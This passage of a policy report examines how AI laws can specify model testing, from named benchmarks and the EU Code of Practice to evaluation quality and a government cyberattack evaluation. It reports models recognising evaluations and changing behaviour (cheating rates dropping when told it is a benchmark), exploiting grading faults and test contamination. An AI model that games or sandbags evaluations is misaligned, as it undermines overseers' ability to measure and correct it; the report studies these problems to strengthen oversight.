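The same audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This is called contamination, and it usually happens by accident, when public test questions end up in the text that developers collect from the internet. If the test measures dangerous ability, the inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is on a test of safe behaviour, because the model can learn the expected replies to the listed questions and still respond badly when the wording changes. A company can also deliberately train a model to score higher or lower, whichever benefits the company.

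### What counts as a success

A law that names a benchmark and a pass mark also has to specify how to score the runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours under three different scoring rules. METR said the figures were not robust.

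If a statute required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the threshold on one of METR's three figures and well above it on the other two. A developer could pick the figure below the threshold, and no one could show from the statute that the choice was wrong.

Scorers of any task-based test have to decide how to count some runs. For example, a model may reach the required result by exploiting a fault in the program that marks its work. The scorer can count that run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Someone measuring coding skill would probably call it a failure, but someone worried about a model escaping its developer's control might find it more alarming that the model found the fault. The scoring rule therefore depends on the risk the law addresses, and a drafter who names a benchmark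 built for another purpose also adopts its scoring rule.

### What named tests do well

Naming a test in law still has advantages, and Virginia's experience shows some of them. A police chief could look up an algorithm on a published list. An unlisted vendor could see what score it needed, and a police department that wanted to use an unlisted algorithm could ask the state to review it. Small and large companies needed the same score, and an official could apply the standard without understanding face recognition.

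Common tests also let people compare products, which they could not do if each company wrote its own test. By February 2023 NIST had evaluated more than 300 one-to-many algorithms from over 100 developers, and the best matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot category, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Virginia's 98% minimum permitted about 17 times as many misses as the best algorithm made.

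NIST's work on demographic differences is an even better example. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and found a wide range of differences in accuracy between groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Some vendors did much better than others, which gave buyers a reason to choose carefully and the weaker vendors a target.

These advantages depend on an independent body running the test. The Chinese rules set the numbers but leave the questions to the companies, so the results are of little use for comparing products. New York City's rules set the formula and require an independent auditor, but too few employers publish their results for job applicants to compare employers.

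### Can drafters repair a named test?

The simplest fix is an expiry date, and Virginia used one. The provisions that contained the 98% rule expired on 1 July 2026, and the earlier law for campus police returned. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, campus police may not buy or deploy facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. The expiry removed the permission that the test had supported, but a better test would have required a new law.

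For police powers, that is a cautious default. In a duty on AI developers, the same drafting would have the opposite effect, because no test would be required once the duty expired. A drafter could avoid this by replacing the named test, when it expires, with a general duty to test adequately. The period before expiry would also need to be short. Virginia's rule lasted four years, while FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in about 14 months.

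Secret questions reduce both contamination and training to the test. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers hand over their software and NIST runs it on photographs that it holds. The four-month gap between submissions also stops developers from learning the test by trial and error. Secrecy is harder to arrange for a large AI model, which normally runs on its developer's computers. Unless the testing body can run the model itself, it has to send its questions to the company, so they are no longer fully secret after the first use. Secrecy can also be weakened when an AI company funds the benchmark. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, and Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that the company had access to many of the problems and solutions, though not to a set that Epoch had held back.

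Keeping the test questions secret also reduces legal certainty. A company cannot check in advance whether it will pass, and may not understand why it failed. Publishing a practice set from the same source would help. Outsiders also cannot look for faulty questions, which matters when errors turn up in 42% of a benchmark that specialists wrote with care. An independent reviewer would need to see the questions and retire those that are wrong.

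A statute can instead refer to "the current version" of a test, so that the law changes when the test does. The 2024 Chinese document does this for other standards, treating an undated reference as a reference to the latest edition. This saves the legislature from passing amendments, but the pass mark stays the same when the test changes. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's original problems does not mean the same as 50% on the corrected set. Whoever maintains the test can therefore make the law stricter or looser without a vote, which is a particular problem when the maintainer is a private standards organisation. The maintainer can also rename or drop the test. NIST split the Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes with new names, and Virginia's code kept the old name until the rule expired. This caused no harm because NIST left its submission procedures unchanged.

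Legislators can keep more control by putting the test in an annex and giving an executive body the power to amend it. The European Commission has this kind of power over the AI Act's computing threshold, and Article 51 also lets it add benchmarks and indicators. The car rules show that updating a test this way can be slow. A United Nations forum adopted the new laboratory test cycle in March 2014, and the EU began to apply it three and a half years later.

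The law may also limit what an agency can change. When the Commission introduced the road test, it initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, to allow for the difference in conditions. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to do this because only the legislature could change the limit. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not settle whether the Commission had exceeded its power. A drafter who wants an agency to be able to change a pass mark as well as the test procedure should write that power into the statute.

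None of these repairs would have stopped Volkswagen, which cheated on a test that regulators could have updated every year. Regulators caught it through the ban on defeat devices, after someone had measured the cars in different conditions. An AI law that names a test could include a similar ban on training a model to behave differently on that test than on comparable tasks. Enforcing the ban would take extra work, but a regulator could use familiar methods, such as rewriting the questions or building new tasks of the same difficulty, and look for a large difference in the scores. An honest developer's model could also show a difference, for instance if test questions got into its training data by accident, so the regulator would need the training records before it accused anyone.

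## What does "state of the art" oblige a developer to do?

A state-of-the-art clause requires methods at the current forefront without naming any of them. The duty therefore changes when researchers find a better test, whereas a law that named a benchmark would have to be amended. The EU AI Act words its main testing duty for the largest models this way. Somebody still has to decide which methods are at the forefront at a given time, as judges and regulators have had to do for nuclear reactors, customer databases and tugboats.

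### Three levels in German law

West Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to license a nuclear plant only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In 1972 the authorities issued a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a nearby farm sued, and an appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the statute.

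The court compared three phrases that a legislature can use to keep a law up to date with technology. "Generally recognised technical rules" are what most practising technicians accept. An official can find out the majority opinion fairly easily, but that opinion lags behind new technology. A method can be "state of the art" without being generally recognised or confirmed in practice, so newer methods count, but courts and agencies find the facts harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" goes further and ties the duty to what researchers know. The court added that if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

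Suppose most boiler makers fit a safety valve, two leading firms also fit a sensor that detects cracks, and a university laboratory has shown that the sensor misses one dangerous kind of crack. Generally recognised rules require the valve, and the state of the art also requires the sensor. A maker bound by existing scientific knowledge must also deal with the cracks the sensor misses before it can sell the boiler.

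The court accepted that open wording passes difficult work from parliament to agencies and courts. It thought rigid rules would be worse because they would hold back both technical development and safety, and it called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It tolerated some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule. The statute allowed some risk, but the more harm an accident could cause, the less likely it had to be.

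German law contains about forty such general clauses by some counts, and their variety adds to the uncertainty, according to DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 1985 that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a plaintiff's brief in a later nuclear case.

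### Customer data, defective products and tugboats

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses "state of the art" more loosely. A company must take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures and the kind of data it handles. A company with a low-risk database can therefore choose an older, cheaper measure.

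Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that this defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's practice. The court's adviser said, for example, that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of a study that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. A new directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the defence and extends the law to software.

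The best-known American case concerns two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a radio receiver, so the crews missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit still held the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Later courts often quote this reasoning. In American law, an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question.

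### Article 55 and the Code's glossary

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It also requires a provider to attack its model as an adversary would and document the results. The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict. A protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it and agreed on it, which is close to the German idea of generally recognised rules, while a method at the forefront may be a few months old and backed by one research team.

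The Act does not define "state of the art". For high-risk AI systems, Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but Article 55, which covers the largest models, omits "generally acknowledged". The omission suggests that methods too new to be generally acknowledged count for those models, although legislators added the rules for them late in the negotiations and may not have compared the two texts. The German version of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, the term from the Kalkar decision. But EU courts interpret terms in EU law independently of national law, so German case law is only a guide.

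For companies that signed it, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies definitions. The table sets them beside the German phrases.

| Phrase | Used in | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | German law | What most practising technicians accept |
| State of the art | German law | Advanced methods, even without general recognition |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | German nuclear law | The latest science, even if industry cannot yet apply it |
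| Best practice | EU Code | What providers of the largest models accept as best at the time |
| State of the art | EU Code | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
| Appropriate | EU Code | What is suitable and necessary for the purpose, by best practice, the state of the art or something newer |

At Germany's lowest level, a whole profession, including engineers who work for insurers, inspectors and universities, decides what counts as a generally recognised rule. The Code's lowest level, best practice, is what the regulated companies accept among themselves. The Code's "state of the art" also includes research, which brings it closer to the strictest German phrase than the shared wording suggests.

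How advanced an "appropriate" measure must be under the Code depends on the purpose. The term can mean ordinary best practice or extend beyond the state of the art. Under Recital (a), however, appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The Code is stricter about evaluations. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the forefront is the minimum. The Code uses the same words for how signatories model risks, estimate them and draw out a model's abilities. Measure 3.2 contains no exception, so it is unclear whether the one in recital (a) applies. A sensible reading would allow the exception in easy cases. For example, if a model cannot answer school chemistry questions even after its developer has trained away its refusals and given it good tools, a costly human uplift study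 on nerve agents would add nothing. However, few models above the EU's computing threshold are that weak.

When signatories rely on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a newer method to comply, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of why they chose it and to show the AI Office their reasons on request. They need not gather the reasons in one place until the office asks. The duty is useful because it lets the AI Office compare the stated reasons with the research available on the date of the choice. It would be more useful if the Code also required developers to write down their reasons before seeing the results, since a company that compiles them later knows which choices it needs to defend.

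### Who decides where the forefront lies?

Under the AI Act, the developer decides what the state of the art requires, and the AI Office examines that choice afterwards. The Act does not require a licence, whereas Germany's nuclear authorities judged the precautions before anyone could build a reactor. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026.

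In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is working with definitions it has little power over. Her example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the dangerous tasks it declined. OpenAI thus chose to risk overstating the model's ability rather than missing it, and she points out that the company presented this choice as an ordinary technical detail. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such decisions, and that each developer be required to add its own choices to the list.

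Her argument is strongest where two respectable methods risk different errors, and weaker where one method is plainly better. For example, training a model not to refuse before a test is better than counting its refusals as failures. A regulator could reasonably say that the forefront includes the better method and excludes the worse one without deciding what "safe" means.

Another difficulty is that AI companies keep some of their testing methods private. A regulator could hardly penalise a developer for not using a technique known only to a competitor. The Court of Justice's approach to product liability would be a workable rule here. It would count published research even if no company had adopted it, but not a competitor's secret method.

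### Can the companies lower the standard together?

The Code's chairs expected its safety and security chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies. An industry that small can change its own best practice quickly. If most of these companies stopped running human uplift studies because of the cost, the studies would no longer be best practice under the glossary's definition.

The definition of the state of the art guards against a falling standard, because it refers to research and to methods "beyond best practice". If a university or a government institute kept running uplift studies, the forefront would stay where it was, much as the few tugs with radios helped to show that the others had lagged. But outside researchers need access to the models, especially versions without safety training. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give such versions to an adequate number of independent evaluators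 after release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, though the companies write the criteria for selecting the evaluators.

Competition law offers some protection against open collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The law offers much less protection if companies independently stop a practice after noticing that others have stopped.

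### Is the duty foreseeable enough to support a fine?

A company should be able to tell in advance what conduct a regulator can punish, but "the forefront of relevant research" changes monthly and experts disagree about it. Following the Code also does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

The Kalkar decision only partly answers this. The German court was considering a licensing system, where a company learned what the authorities wanted before it built anything, while an AI developer may learn this only after release. But EU courts do accept open wording in cases about fines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs expert advice to understand it, particularly if the company carries on a professional activity. The developers of the largest models have such expertise in-house, since they employ many of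 the people who write the research.

In practice, regulators tend to punish conduct that falls far short of the state of the art. The UK's data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million under the GDPR in 2020, after attackers obtained the details of more than 400,000 customers. It found that the airline could have used well-known protections, some already available in its operating system. A developer that tested for cyberattack ability with only a multiple-choice quiz would likewise have little reason to be surprised by a fine. The outcome is uncertain when a developer used last year's good method and a better one appeared a few months before release. A fine in that case would be hard to justify without earlier guidance from the AI Office.

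### Does the clause reward better testing?

A developer that invents a stronger test pays for it and may find a danger that delays its product. Once the developer publishes the method, it becomes part of the forefront and competitors have to match it. That can suit a large company, since its competitors then bear the cost too, but it is hard on a small one. The obligation to match published methods also gives each developer a reason to keep a method private if it would be expensive to repeat for every later model.

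Under recital (f) of the Code, a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should count as an advance in the state of the art. This mainly helps developers who find more efficient ways to test. A developer whose test reveals more but takes more resources gets no special credit, although the words "at least" make clear that the test is allowed.

Lawyers may still prefer familiar methods because a developer can defend a common test by pointing out that its competitors use it. It has to justify a new test to officials who have never seen it. After release, however, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report to the AI Office if a better evaluation method materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, so it cannot rely indefinitely on the test it ran at launch.

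### When the best test is not good enough

Some risks have no adequate test. The clearest current example is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, even a carefully designed evaluation can produce misleading results.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They asked each model whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from an evaluation (413 records) or from real use (333 records). Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

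These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it notices unprompted or acts on what it notices. The measurement is also easily skewed. Questions chosen to suit one model understated other models' recognition by up to 0.08, and about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real-use records came from which model had produced the record.

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are higher, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which collected them in November.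 A judge model rated the internal evidence as linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one sentence to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls it very tentative.

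OpenAI found the opposite on a test of whether models respect warnings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI's researchers compared six models' test results with similar situations in anonymised records of the company's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, and they did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately.

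*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research which found that adding or removing a model's statements that it is being tested has at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. A model that recognises a test without saying so could still answer differently.

A developer cannot solve this by running the same test more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues show this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in real use, and the other shows it half the time in both settings. Their average scores are the same, so the average cannot tell them apart. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and passes because the limit is 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the model should have failed.

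### What the clause then requires

The Code's glossary treats detecting an evaluation and underperforming as a form of deception by the model. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise" the risk of this. They therefore have to use the best techniques available, but they do not have to succeed. The wider quality criteria in Appendix 3 also apply.

At the end of 2026, the best techniques arguably include these:

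- measuring how easily the model recognises each test, which Li and colleagues' published tool allows for any model that testers can query;
- comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did;
- suppressing the internal signals of recognition and running the test again.

Anthropic tried the last of these on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Large developers have already done all three, so another large developer would struggle to argue that they go beyond the state of the art.

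Each technique has limits. A new model has no records of real use before its release. Developers can instead have the new model rewrite the last replies in old conversations, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Suppressing internal signals requires access to the model's workings, which outside testers often lack.

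A developer could use the best available methods and still not know whether its model is safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the test. Under Article 55(1)(a) alone, such testing could still comply, because the duty is to evaluate by the best available methods.

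Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable for release. On peralice's tentative figures, a developer with a 10% limit on cheating would pass Fable 5.2 at 7% or fail it at 34%, depending on one sentence in the prompt. No reasonable margin covers a gap of that size, so the developer would need a better test, other evidence or a restricted release.

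This comes close to the Kalkar rule that an authority must refuse a licence when the necessary precaution does not yet exist. But the German authority made that decision, whereas under the Code the developer sets the limit, chooses the margin and decides whether its own doubts are small enough.

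## What makes an evaluation good enough under the EU Code of Practice?

A developer can choose the best available test and still run it badly, with too few attempts or with a model that refuses half the tasks. Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore adds quality criteria to Measure 3.2's requirement that evaluations be state of the art. These criteria apply to a signatory's full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training, need not meet them.

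Measure 3.2 gives unranked examples of suitable methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model to find unexpected abilities or behaviour, so benchmarks alone would not be enough.

### Rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary also gives examples of how a signatory might demonstrate each.

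| Criterion | Meaning | Examples of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test as run | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; keeping test questions out of training data; rerunning with different prompts and settings; reading the records of individual runs |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | Describing the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is |
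| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Peer review; successful repeats by independent third parties; secure release of data and code to the AI Office; use of public interfaces and standards |

None of these examples is compulsory. The glossary introduces them with "e.g.", whereas it defines "including" as introducing the minimum a signatory must do. A signatory that reported no measure of statistical uncertainty could argue that it had shown internal validity in another way. The AI Office might reject the argument, but it could not cite a missing compulsory item.

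Under the Code, an evaluation can count as reproducible even if the public cannot repeat it, which is often the case. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. The analysis found similar practices across the industry. A developer in that position could still satisfy the Code by giving the AI Office its data and code, though the office would need the staff and computing power to use them.

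### Elicitation

Appendix 3.2 addresses low scores caused by weak testing. It requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Deception is harder to rule out now that models often recognise tests.

The appendix also requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenarios. For example, if a scenario involves a criminal gang with two programmers who build attack software around the model, the testers need software at least as good. The test must also match how the developer expects people to use the model. If the model will run inside a coding assistant with a browser and a command line, testers must give it equivalent tools.

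The developer writes the scenarios, so it partly decides how hard it has to test. A scenario about a lone amateur with a chat window requires less demanding tests than one about a gang. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation limits how far a developer can exploit this, but it does not specify how capable an attacker the testers must imitate.

The Code describes attackers who might steal a model's parameters in more detail than Appendix 3.2 describes the misuse actor. For the rules on protecting parameters, the glossary describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

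### Safeguards, staff and time

Under Appendix 3.3, how much testing a safeguard needs depends on how much the release decision relies on it. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent even with its safeguards removed, a filter for such requests needs little testing. If the model can help, the case for release may rest entirely on the filter, and the developer must test it against people trying to defeat it.

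An average blocking rate is a poor guide in that situation, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). The appendix also requires signatories to consider how people have already bypassed their safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

Appendix 3.4 requires the team that runs the tests to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team that tests for biological weapons needs biologists as well as programmers. The Code's examples of qualifications include a relevant PhD, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

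The team must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about the model and, where appropriate, its reasoning records and internal signals. It needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". This gives testers grounds to demand help when a score looks suspiciously low.

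The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Because the period is an example, a developer may justify a shorter one for a familiar benchmark. A human uplift study that has to recruit volunteers could easily need longer.

### Outside evaluators

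Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the in-house team. They must have expertise in the risk and in testing, handle information securely and, if they need confidential material, have an agreement to protect it. The developer must give them adequate access, time and resources. It may not undermine their work by storing or analysing their test inputs and the model's answers without permission.

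"Independent" means free of financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A fee for one job does not necessarily create dependence, but a testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company would struggle to meet the definition.

A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

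A developer could qualify for the second exception after a half-hearted search, because evaluators may turn down low fees or restrictive contracts. The developer must justify relying on the exception in its report to the AI Office, so the office can ask what terms the developer offered. The Code does not specify how much extra uncertainty the developer must allow for.

### What the AI Office sees

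Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and the resources the testers had. It must compare scores across versions of the model and, where possible, with human performance. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. These items are compulsory because they follow the word "including".

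That is a higher standard than developers' public reports used to meet. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about reports from the time of Claude Opus 4, complained that Google DeepMind judged its models' cyber abilities safe without stating a threshold. For one group of cyber tests, Anthropic had written only that the new model generally did better than the old one. Neither statement would be enough in a Model Report.

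The developer must also draw and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, such as complete records of a model's attempts. An official who reads them may notice that the model refused, that a tool crashed or that the scoring program accepted a wrong answer. Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but may miss a rare one. The chance that they include a bad run is about 97% if half of the runs went wrong, but only about 23% if 5% did. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and developers must include any other run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

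### The route for similar models

A company that releases a new model every few months would repeat much of this work, so Appendix 2 lets it rely on an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must meet several conditions for the risk in question:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
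- the developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model. It may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk before release and does not have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its report. The developer must still run the benchmarks and explain in the report why the model qualifies.

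A reference model can be one that completed the Code's full process and whose report the AI Office has received. It can also be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some reference models may therefore never have gone through testing that met Appendix 3.

Small increases could also add up. If model B counts as similar to model A and then completes the process, it can serve as the reference for model C. If five successive releases each scored two points higher than the one before, the last would score ten points above the original model. A careful developer would notice, but Appendix 2 does not require developers to compare the latest model with the original.

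### A cyberattack in 32 steps

A result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows what the criteria require in practice. The institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack to extract data from a protected database. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent program with a common collection of hacking tools.

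The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The institute then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier checkpoint had failed.

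With only ten attempts, chance can strongly affect a result. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint's success on the second network is better evidence that it was stronger.

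Whether ten attempts are enough also depends on the risk tier that the developer has set. If the tier is "can complete a 32-step attack without help", one genuine success is enough to show that the model has reached it. If the tier is a success rate above 5%, like the limit in the illustrative clause earlier in this report, both results exceed it, because even the lower interval starts at 7%. If the tier is 50%, neither result shows whether the model is above or below it.

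For internal validity, someone would also need to read the successful runs and check that the model carried out the attack and did not exploit a fault in the simulation. The institute has published a description of the network, so a developer would need to check whether that description was in the model's training data. Repeating the test with different prompts and agent software would show how much the result depends on them.

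Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that point. An attacker with more tokens would probably succeed more often. Under Appendix 3.2, a developer whose scenarios include such an attacker could not rely on the 100-million-token result as an upper limit on performance.

Weaknesses in external validity, by contrast, tend to make the model look more capable than it would be in a real attack. The simulated network had no security staff, the model already had access to it, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A developer cannot assume that these weaknesses cancel out the effect of the limited budget, because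 nobody has measured the size of either effect.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into harm. But safeguards or a lack of determined attackers could also explain why no catastrophe followed, and Appendix 3.2 is about what a capable attacker could do.

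Small samples also make results hard to reproduce. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, while the AI Security Institute later reported 3 of 10. On expert-level tasks, the institute's post put Mythos Preview at 73%, but Digital Watch reported 68.6%, just below GPT-5.5's 71.4%. Extra runs or a changed set of tasks could explain these differences. To judge which model is more dangerous, a reader needs the details that Measure 7.3 requires developers to provide.

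The same results expose a weakness in the route for similar models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest narrow hacking tasks every time. If two models both score 100% on tasks like these, they would look equally safe on a lightweight benchmark, even if one finished the 32-step attack twice as often. The developer would have to treat that difference as disqualifying if it knew about it, but it might not find out unless somebody ran the longer test.

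### How developers' published tests compare

The public does not see full Model Reports, so outsiders comparing developers' testing with the Code have to use published documents and questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, made two such comparisons in November 2025. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had disclosed about one leading model each. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* does the same for Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, drawing partly on a company survey.

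| Developer and model | Elicitation in dangerous-capability tests | Longest continuous outside access | Fullest outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Described | No figure | Early versions of the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Described, but not always by test | 2 to 3 weeks | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Described | 3 to 5 weeks | Ordinary model with filters off |
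| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned | Over 5 weeks | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | No figure | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind's outside testers could turn off the filters but could not use a version without refusal training, so when the model declined a dangerous task, they would have had trouble telling whether it could have done it. OpenAI's longest access period was shorter than the 20 business days in the Code's example, but the comparison is rough because the example also covers designing and analysing a test, which evaluators can partly do without the model.

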